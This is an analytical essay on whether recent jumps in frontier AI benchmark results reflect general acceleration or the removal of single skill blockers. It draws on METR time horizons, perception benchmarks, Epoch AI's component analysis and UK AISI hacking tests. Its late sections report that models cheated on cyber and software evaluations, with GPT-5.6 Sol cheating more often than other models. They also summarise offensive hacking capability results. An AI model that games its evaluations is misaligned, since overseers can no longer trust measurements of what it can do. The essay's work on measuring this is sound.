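*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) looked for the remaining weaknesses of frontier AI models by testing them on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, each based on a question that at least one of five AI models had got wrong.

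The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts, their average fell to about 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common types of error were misjudging position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

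Of the 544 questions, 316 (58%) include an image, so questions with images would have produced 58% of the wrong answers even if errors had been spread evenly. Their actual share of 73% means that a question with an image led to a wrong answer at least about twice as often as one without, which is a clear weakness but far from a complete block.

Kelly and colleagues also intervened by varying how much the models reasoned before answering. Larger token budgets can serve the same purpose. More reasoning should correct slips in logic but do little for a model that has misread the picture. It helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones, which is consistent with the error counts and makes it more plausible that perception, rather than careless reasoning, caused the visual failures.

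For the best models, though, these failures are lapses in a skill they mostly have. These models reached 100% on the benchmark's measure of success within four tries. Making the models perfectly reliable would hardly change their scores on short visual questions, but it could matter a lot on long tasks with many visual steps.

### What counts as a perception error

Perception may also be too broad to treat as a single blocker. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21 abilities. Eight AI models all failed the same 16% of the questions in each of three runs, but they all failed 62% of the counting questions and 25% of those on recognising contours. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of the abilities but trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. An evaluator who suspects poor perception would do better to supply counts, positions and colours separately.

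Researchers also disagree about where perception ends. Kelly and colleagues class miscounting as a perception error. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* describes an AI model that counted three structures in a cropped image that clearly showed four, and attributes such failures to limits in recognition and reasoning. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tests whether AI models can turn a grid of colours into a table of numbers, and they fail on surprisingly small grids. Yet the part of the network that processes the image retains much more of the grid than the model's answer contains. The model seems to lose information between seeing the grid and writing the answer, so a reader of the transcript would probably mislabel the error as a failure to see.

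Automatic labelling adds errors. Suppose perception causes 20% of failures, and an AI labeller correctly identifies 90% of these but also wrongly attributes 20% of the other failures to perception. It will then attribute 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34% of all failures to perception. People could estimate the size of this error by labelling a random sample of the same failures. They should not know which AI model made each attempt, or they may find the blocker they expect.

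### A null result from METR's tasks

Evaluators could skip most of this work if simple properties of a task predicted where AI models fail. A researcher tested this on METR's records of AI models attempting its tasks. GPT-5.4 entered the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools as a model attempting it, and recorded about 25 properties, nearly all as present or absent. These included whether a model could easily check its own score, whether the task resembled those that developers train on, whether it needed new ideas, and whether it could be split into short parts.

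The researcher then measured how much harder each task was for AI models than expected from its length. To do this, the researcher subtracted the actual success rate from the rate predicted by the time-horizon curve, and averaged the difference over four AI models: two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6).

The three properties the researcher had picked in advance as most promising had small effects, one in the wrong direction. In a wider set, only one property had a significant effect in the expected direction. AI models did slightly better when known approaches were enough to solve the task, but the effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures. With so many properties tested, this result could easily be luck.

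The data may have been too crude to show a pattern. Nearly all the tasks involve software and have automatic graders, so they may not differ enough from one another. Present-or-absent labels discard a lot of detail, and the researcher checked only some of GPT-5.4's labels. Errors in the human completion times make some tasks look unexpectedly hard or easy. METR also scores cheating as zero, even on tasks the model could have solved honestly. Several properties may matter at once and overlap.

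The result is weak evidence against shared blockers. The properties describe broad features of a task, but a blocker may be as specific as an inability to read a chart. Averaging results across four AI models also hides a skill that only one of them has. For example, it blurs Opus 4.6's large lead over Opus 4.5 on the RE-Bench tasks, which an evaluator would want to explain.

The researcher still suspects that AI models do best on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve a solution in small steps while watching the score. The second idea would fit Opus 4.6's gains on optimisation tasks, and METR could test it by hiding the running score from both Opus models. If the newer model then lost most of its lead, the ability to use that feedback would be a likely cause of the jump.

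## Did unrelated tasks improve too?

A new AI model may have gained a missing skill needed for one group of tasks and also become better at everything else. If it gained only that skill, its scores on tasks that don't need the skill should rise at the old pace. A much larger gain on those tasks would refute the single-skill explanation.

### Choosing the tasks

Suppose the jump came on a benchmark of office tasks, and the suspected skill is reading charts. Office tasks without charts would be a weak test because they may share other features with the original tasks, such as the tools or the answer format. An evaluator would learn more from an unfamiliar board game, or from translation tasks graded by a bilingual reader. The scoring method should also differ, because a model that has only learned to satisfy automatic graders will do better on automatically graded tests of any subject.

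The unrelated tasks should be ones the developer has not recently trained for. If the same release included heavy training on board games, a gain on board games would be a second narrow improvement. Outsiders seldom know what a developer trained on. Using new tasks protects against memorised answers, but the model may still have practised the same kind of work. A developer can train for a test knowing only its topics, a complaint that *how to game the metr plot* makes about METR's tasks.

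The tasks also need to leave room for improvement, and the evaluator needs older models' results on the same tasks to know what gain to expect. Suppose a developer's models usually gain 3 points per release on outside benchmarks, and the new one gains 9. On a single benchmark of 100 tasks, with scores near 50% and independent results, the standard error of the gain is about 7 points, so the extra 6 could easily be luck. With five such benchmarks, the standard error of the average gain is about 3 points, so an extra 6 is nearly two standard errors.

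The set of available benchmarks is also biased. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* suggests that researchers may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make progress look more general than it is. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises the concern that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them.

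The Remote Labor Index meets several of these requirements. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI model completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 has reached 15.8%.

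Fable 5 accounts for much of the apparent acceleration in Anthropic's public ECI scores. It also leads on freelance projects, which suggests that the jump extended well beyond programming and mathematics. But the projects have things in common, such as long stretches of work with files, so a single skill could have helped with many of them. The newer models also had better agent software than the earlier ones, so the rise from 2.5% on these projects is a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved.

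A test can also be too hard to be useful here. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. When every model misses the pass mark, it cannot show whether the latest one improved faster than its predecessors.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

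In July 2025, METR looked for the exponential growth it had seen in software tasks in other kinds of work. It took existing scores from nine benchmarks, estimated how long people would need for the tasks, and fitted time horizons. For multiple-choice questions it added the chance c of guessing correctly, which gives a formula of the form

success = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log h − log t))

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
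|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Computer use was roughly two years behind but improving about as fast. The gap was fiftyfold, which is between five and six doublings at four months each.

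The researchers who built OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which looks very much like one weakness holding back many tasks. But time horizons were also short on WebArena, where AI models can read a page's underlying structure instead of relying on a screenshot. Poor clicking may therefore explain much of the OSWorld result without explaining the whole gap.

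METR could not tell whether fields with short horizons would catch up or stall. Later results suggest that computer use, at least, has kept improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. OSWorld 2.0 is a newer version of the benchmark, so these scores can't be placed on METR's 2025 scale.

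Many of the 2025 horizon estimates are rough. For some benchmarks, METR had only a total score, so it had to assume that success fell with task length as steeply as it did on METR's own tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, success falls much more steeply, so the approximate method made the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini look much longer than that of earlier models when it was only somewhat longer. An evaluator who used this method on an unrelated benchmark could mistake such an error for a broad jump in ability.

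Length is also a bad measure of difficulty for some tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a longer video does not necessarily require more steps of reasoning. For such benchmarks, the plain score is more informative than the horizon.

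No field in the comparison showed growth slower than exponential, so the trend probably didn't depend on one peculiarity of METR's tasks. This is weaker evidence of general acceleration, because similar growth rates don't show that the fields sped up together. Apart from driving, all the fields also had benchmarks that are easy to run and score, and reinforcement learning works best on that kind of task.

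### METR's update of November 2026

METR's usual tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. By 2026 these tasks were too easy for the best AI models, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours based on them are unreliable. For its 20 November 2026 update, METR added much longer tasks and some that are hard to score.

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on the largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models have since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

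That doubling time is about 110 days. In January, METR had estimated 89 days for the period since 2024 using its enlarged suite, and 109 days using the original one. The tasks and periods differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the November result shows very fast progress continuing, with no sign that the trend had steepened again.

The results were weaker on work that requires judgement and gives no quick feedback. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

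Models are getting better at designing evaluations, however. According to Newsroom America, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If none of the designs was useful, the bar is presumably lower than what METR would need for its own work.

This is evidence that AI models had gained more than a skill at tasks with checkable answers. But two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a rate of improvement, and nobody measured how quickly models were improving at evaluation design before, so the evidence can't show whether progress in judgement has accelerated. Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

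METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", based mainly on one exercise in training a small language model efficiently and on information from Anthropic. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Strong results on one optimisation task are weak evidence of how well a model works in other fields.

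Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares ECI-based estimates of the task lengths that OpenAI's and Google's models can handle at 80% reliability with the companies' internal figures from real work. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the task length OpenAI's models could handle in real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

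Some of the gap may come from the estimates. Naam's reconstruction gives September's best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, but METR's own figure in November was at most 27 hours at 50%. Since a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, the reconstruction is probably too high. Some real assignments may also be impossible to complete. The difference in growth rates is more important evidence than the size of the gap, because a constant gap would not affect the pace of progress. If AI models keep improving more slowly on real work, the acceleration is at least partly limited to tasks with clear answers.

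### When nearly every task needs the skill

The strictest test uses tasks that don't need the suspected skill, but some skills, like understanding instructions, are so widely useful that few such tasks exist. One could reasonably object that a skill this broad is general ability, and that the distinction between faster progress and one new skill is false.

The 100-task benchmark shows how the distinction breaks down. If all 100 tasks need S, instead of only 40, the expected score becomes

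score = 100gs

Raising g from 0.3 to 0.6 now has exactly the same effect as raising s from 0.3 to 0.6. No pattern of successes within the benchmark can show which one rose, and the label "general" for one of them is arbitrary.

Even then, general acceleration and a gain in one skill can look different over time. If s is already 0.9, perfecting S raises the score by at most 11%, and later progress has to come from something else, whereas general acceleration would continue. The objection is therefore strong against classifying a single jump, but much weaker against measuring whether the faster rate lasts.

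### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

The objection also depends on why AI models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want them all.

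AI history has examples that resemble both a single new skill and broader progress. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, could do nothing else. Language models trained only to predict text overtook many programs that researchers had built for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI examined benchmark scores with principal-component analysis. The method computes a weighted sum of each AI model's benchmark scores, with weights chosen so that the sum captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

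The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise. It had positive weights for benchmarks where a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or building a factory in a video game, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

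A large first component is what the deep world predicts, but the contingent world predicts it too. Suppose ten benchmarks measure ten completely separate abilities, and developers work on all ten for every release. Newer AI models will beat older ones at everything, so the scores will be correlated. If every pair of n benchmarks has correlation ρ, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

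If every pair among ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.45, the first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.45)/10, or about half, of the variance in standardized scores. A single underlying ability could produce the same correlations and therefore the same share.

Removing the time trend helps only a little. An evaluator could check whether a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date is also unusually good at history. But a developer with an unusually large budget might pay for improvements in both, which would again make separate abilities look like one. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

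The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The evidence is only slight because the pattern is borderline and linked to one company's models. The bifactor results from open-weights models also allow for separate abilities alongside a general one, but they don't show how the general one arises.

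Experiments would distinguish the two worlds better than more benchmark scores would. A developer could train two copies of an AI model identically, except for extra practice in one subject, then compare them on other subjects. If practice at programming also improved the translation of legal documents, that would be evidence for the deep world. Outsiders could instead test models on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark, as Epoch AI proposes, and see whether the scores follow the general component. But without knowing the training data, they can't be sure what is unusual to a model.

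In the contingent world, broad progress can still be fast, but developers have to fund work on each subject separately. A broad acceleration caused by higher spending would then fade if spending stopped growing. In the deep world, one successful change could improve performance even in subjects the developer had neglected.

### The argument from finitely many skills

Some forecasters expect the removal of blockers to become much more powerful as AI models approach human ability. Their argument has four premises:

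1. If an AI model can do tasks up to a certain length but not longer ones, it lacks some skill that matters mainly for the longer tasks.
2. People have only a finite number of skills that AI models lack.
3. Each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can work independently for a day needs few extra skills to work for ten days.
4. AI models gain the missing skills at a constant rate.

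Suppose AI models gain one skill a month, and tasks longer than 16 hours require no skills that shorter tasks don't. The models' time horizons would double faster and faster, then shoot up when they gain the last missing skill.

| Rise in horizon | New skills needed | Time at one skill a month | Time if later skills are harder to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 8 | 8 months | 8 months |
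| 2 to 4 hours | 6 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 4 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 8 to 16 hours | 2 | 2 months | 8 months |
| Beyond 16 hours | 0 | No further wait | No further wait |

In the third column, the horizon accelerates even though the AI models learn at a constant speed. An evaluator who measured only horizons would mistakenly report general acceleration.

The fourth premise is doubtful. Skills for long projects may take longer to learn, because examples are scarcer and each takes more computing power to process. If the successive groups of skills in the example took 1, 1⅓, 2 and 4 months per skill, every doubling would take eight months, as in the last column. The gradual acceleration would disappear, but the final leap would remain.

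Another reply is that skills come in degrees. An AI model may go from half of human ability at planning to 60%, then 70%, and eventually to double. This weakens the prediction of a sudden leap, because there may be no moment when it gains the last missing skill. Defenders of the argument accept that skills come in degrees but think this changes little.

If long tasks require few new skills, as the third premise says, the curve relating task length to difficulty should flatten at the long end. Nguyen and Fithian found only one flat stretch in METR's data, between 2 and 30 minutes, which is far from the long end. So far the data don't support the premise, but the curve could still flatten at greater lengths, because METR's suite had few tasks longer than a day.

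The final leap also depends on how one defines a horizon. METR measures whether an AI model succeeds at a task, not whether it does as well as a person, and people often fail at very long tasks. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years' work, but many other mathematicians had tried and failed. A model with exactly human abilities would fail at most such problems too, so its 50% horizon would be finite. If the horizon instead compared the model with people, it would be infinite, as Kwa and colleagues noted, because a model that could do everything as well as a professional would match people on tasks of any length.

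*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI models' success rates with people's actual success rates. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate falls to the human level. If the model's success rate falls no faster than people's as tasks get longer, the two rates may never meet, in which case the horizon has no limit.

That makes the estimate extremely unstable near human level, so a large jump in this kind of horizon is poor evidence of a large jump in ability. A related discussion is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. But if properly motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 36 minutes. The same assumption moves the estimated date for reaching human level much less, from early to late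 2026.

The argument gives a plausible reason why removing a few late blockers could matter a great deal. It doesn't establish that horizons must accelerate, or help determine whether a particular jump has already begun that acceleration.

### Reporting how broad and how lasting the gain is

There is no sharp line between widely useful skills and general ability, so evaluators would do better to report two measurements than to label a jump as either faster progress or one new skill. The first is which kinds of task improved faster than usual, with separate results for each. The second is how the rate of improvement after the jump compares with the rate before it. A skill might improve one kind of task out of ten and leave the later rate unchanged, or improve eight out of ten and keep raising scores for years.

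Step-by-step reasoning is hard to classify because it seems like one skill but helps with programming, mathematics, science and many other subjects. An AI model that writes out its reasoning before answering can break a problem into parts, check them and change its approach. The arrival of this ability in 2024 produced a recognisable jump, which a benchmark of unrelated subjects would show as a broad gain. Epoch AI's measures, except WeirdML V2, also show a faster rate of progress since then.

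This may be partly because reasoning has more room to improve than most skills. Once an AI model can read every chart correctly, for example, more training in chart reading adds nothing. Reasoning can become longer and more reliable, and developers can train it on ever harder problems, so a single technique can cause steady progress for years.

The results for 2025 fit this pattern. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. That didn't happen, and horizons instead doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run.

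The gains from reasoning span a wide range of tasks, but with gaps. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, longer reasoning helped far less with images than with text. How fast judgement is improving is still unknown. METR could start to measure this by having the same people score evaluation designs from successive AI models, without knowing which model wrote each one. Faster improvement on checkable tasks has lasted about two years, far longer than a one-off step would explain, though the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted may still come.

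## Applying the checks to the 2026 jump in cyber tests

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded the trend that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured for hacking tasks. AISI published the results in May and said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. AISI and others have since published enough to apply most of the checks to this jump, but they have not published a breakdown by skill, which would matter most.

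### The trend before the jump

AISI's suite consists of self-contained tasks in which an AI model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculates 80% time horizons with models limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

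In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. AISI had therefore raised its estimate of the pace by 70%, from 1.5 doublings a year to about 2.6, shortly before the two new models exceeded it.

Other measurements support the faster figure. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for roughly the same period. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran a separate study of hacking tasks with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

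AISI also refitted its trend leaving out one earlier model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The old trend therefore doesn't depend on any one model. It could still depend on a cluster of tasks, because every refit used the same tasks.

### Two results from the same month

The trend had only two new points, both from models released in April. If each horizon has a typical error of half a doubling, the slope between two models released a month apart has a standard error of about 8.5 doublings a year, more than three times the old rate. The two results are good evidence that the level rose, but they are too close together to give a useful estimate of the new slope.

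The jump is less likely to be a lucky result because it appeared in models from two developers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one model family. But two companies can remove the same blocker in the same month, especially if they train their models in similar ways.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI saw the new hacking abilities as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. This explanation is plausible, but scores on hacking tasks can't confirm it.

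### The token limit and the six longest tasks

AISI gave the models the same token limit and a simple harness, so a more generous set-up for the newest models did not cause the jump. The limit still affects what the test measures. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit, so its earlier failures on that task came from the limit rather than a missing skill.

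An AI model can therefore solve more tasks under a fixed token limit just by using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on the hacking tasks they could solve, so greater efficiency may explain part of the jump.

But raising the token limit makes the time horizon harder to measure. In May, AISI found that success rates with no limit were too high to calculate a horizon. In July, it estimated the frontier time horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is longer than the longest task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so it depends on extrapolation.

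The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, because the suite has only six of them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. But if it could reliably solve only 80% of all the eight-hour tasks that AISI might have written, and always failed the rest, it would still have a 0.8⁶, or 26%, chance of solving all six. If it could solve only 61%, the chance would be 5%. To be reasonably sure that the true share was above 80%, AISI would need to see it solve every task in a set of at least 14 independent tasks of this length.

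The lower part of the scale may be distorted too. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon. If AISI's tasks have a similar stretch, earlier models' horizons rose too easily, so the old trend overstates their progress. This would explain little of a jump to two hours, because most of that jump lies above 30 minutes.

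Cheating may also have distorted the scores. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On software tasks, METR (2026) found that its horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. With only six long tasks, one or two solutions obtained by cheating could noticeably change a horizon. It isn't clear whether cheating affected the April results, or by how much.

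### What is known about the tasks gained

The May post doesn't break the gains down by skill. The suite tests several skills, including cryptography, finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and analysing programs without their source code. If most of the gains were in one of these, a shared blocker would be a strong candidate for explaining the jump.

AISI's later publications sort the tasks by difficulty instead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides 70 of them by the experience a person would need:

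- 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge
- 25 for apprentices
- 19 for practitioners
- 8 for experts

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

McFadyen and colleagues came closest to making the necessary comparison. They analysed 71 of AISI's tasks one by one, using ten AI models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They found that newer generations solved tasks that earlier models couldn't, solved tasks more consistently, and used fewer tokens to solve them. The first two gains were largest on the harder tasks.

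A blocker shared across tasks would produce the same result, because the researchers rated each task's difficulty by how often the AI models solved it. Sorting the same 71 tasks by the skill they require, or by how long they take humans, would be more informative.

Progress was also uneven. Across the suites AISI examined, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so a list of the tasks where Mythos Preview improved would also need to include those where it got worse.

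The security company Irregular groups its short challenges by skill, though it tested later models on different tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 22 of these challenges in three areas: network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion (avoiding detection). GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, but that total doesn't show whether it improved more in one area than another.

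Irregular also compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware, where the success rates follow an odd pattern.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones, so something other than their rated difficulty limited its score. All three levels could require a skill it lacks, or the ratings could be poor. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which makes poor ratings more likely.

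### Two simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in a long series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second range, Cooling Tower.

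AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The change from 3 to 6 successes could easily be luck. Even if it is real, it needn't involve a new skill. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising the reliability of each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

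It is also hard to tell why the weaker models stop. AISI's study of open-weight models notes that a stalled model may be unable to carry out a particular step, or unable to keep planning over such a long attack. Poor long-range planning would hold models back on both ranges and on the longest tasks in the main suite. AISI could test this by starting Opus 4.6 at each of the 32 steps, with the earlier ones already done. If Opus 4.6 could do every step separately but not the whole series, its problem would be sustaining the attack rather than a lack of hacking skill.

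The ranges are useful because they don't share the main suite's token limit or its short tasks. But they are also hacking tests, on weakly defended networks, so they can't show whether unrelated abilities improved.

METR's software tasks are a little less closely related to hacking. When AISI included Mythos Preview, the doubling time it calculated from these tasks fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. That is weak evidence against a broad jump, because one extra model can't change a long trend much and the tasks were already too easy to measure the best models well. Anthropic's internal index provides stronger evidence, in favor of a broad jump. The Mythos models have a large lead over the earlier Opus models on it, so a skill useful only for hacking is unlikely to explain the whole rise in cyber scores.

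### Did the faster pace last?

AI models have continued to improve at hacking since May. AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all their completed runs (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It describes the results as a rapid advance since April.

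*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With the newer model, the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

Neither Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, nor Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from October, completed AISI's hardest range, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). So the two Astra models were well ahead of models released a few months earlier, and there was another big advance after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

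This still doesn't prove that the trend is faster. Seven months passed between the release of Mythos Preview and AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra. At the old rate, the horizon would have grown 2.8-fold in that time, so AI models would have solved harder tests even if April's jump had been a one-off step. Zero Energy is also a single all-or-nothing test, so a moderate gain could turn constant failure into constant success. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), but a second step a few months after the first could come from either a faster trend or the removal of another blocker.

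A new doubling time would help settle the matter, but AISI had not announced one on its blog by late October. It may no longer be able to measure one with its old suite. Suppose the horizon in April was two hours with the usual token limit. By November it would be about 5.6 hours at the old rate, or 16 hours if the rate had doubled. The suite's longest task is 12 hours, so AISI would need longer tasks to tell the two apart.

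Progress from April to November was therefore fast, and probably at least as fast as before, but the published results can't show that it was faster. The cause of the original jump is also unsettled. Broad improvement seems more likely than a single hacking skill, because the jump appeared in models from two developers and on two kinds of cyber test, and scores on Anthropic's index also rose. But improvement in one widely useful skill, such as long-range planning, remains a serious alternative explanation.

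### The data that would decide it

AISI could resolve most of this without revealing the tasks. It would need to run one set of tasks, including at least 14 new ones longer than 12 hours, on Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 and both Astra models. It could then publish one row for each combination of task and model, with the model's release date.

If the April gains were concentrated in one skill, and Opus 4.6 solved those tasks when given help with that skill alone, the jump came from removing a shared blocker. Gains across many skills would suggest a broad improvement. In either case, the later models' horizons would show whether April's jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

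| Column | What to record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | Hours an expert needs, and whether AISI timed or estimated them | Does the jump depend on a few poorly measured tasks? |
| Skills required | Labels that two people assign before seeing any results | Were the gains concentrated in one cluster? |
| Task family | Which tasks share a template or target system | How many independent tasks are there? |
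| Successes and attempts | Separate counts at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens | Which tasks did each model gain or lose, and did the limit matter? |
| Tokens used | Tokens spent before each success | Did newer models just work more economically? |
| Cheating | Number of successes that reviewers rejected | Were the gains genuine? |
| First error | The earliest mistake that made each attempt fail | Did older models keep failing at the same kind of step? |
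| Success with help | Successes and attempts when the model gets help with only the suspected skill | Was that skill all the older models lacked? |
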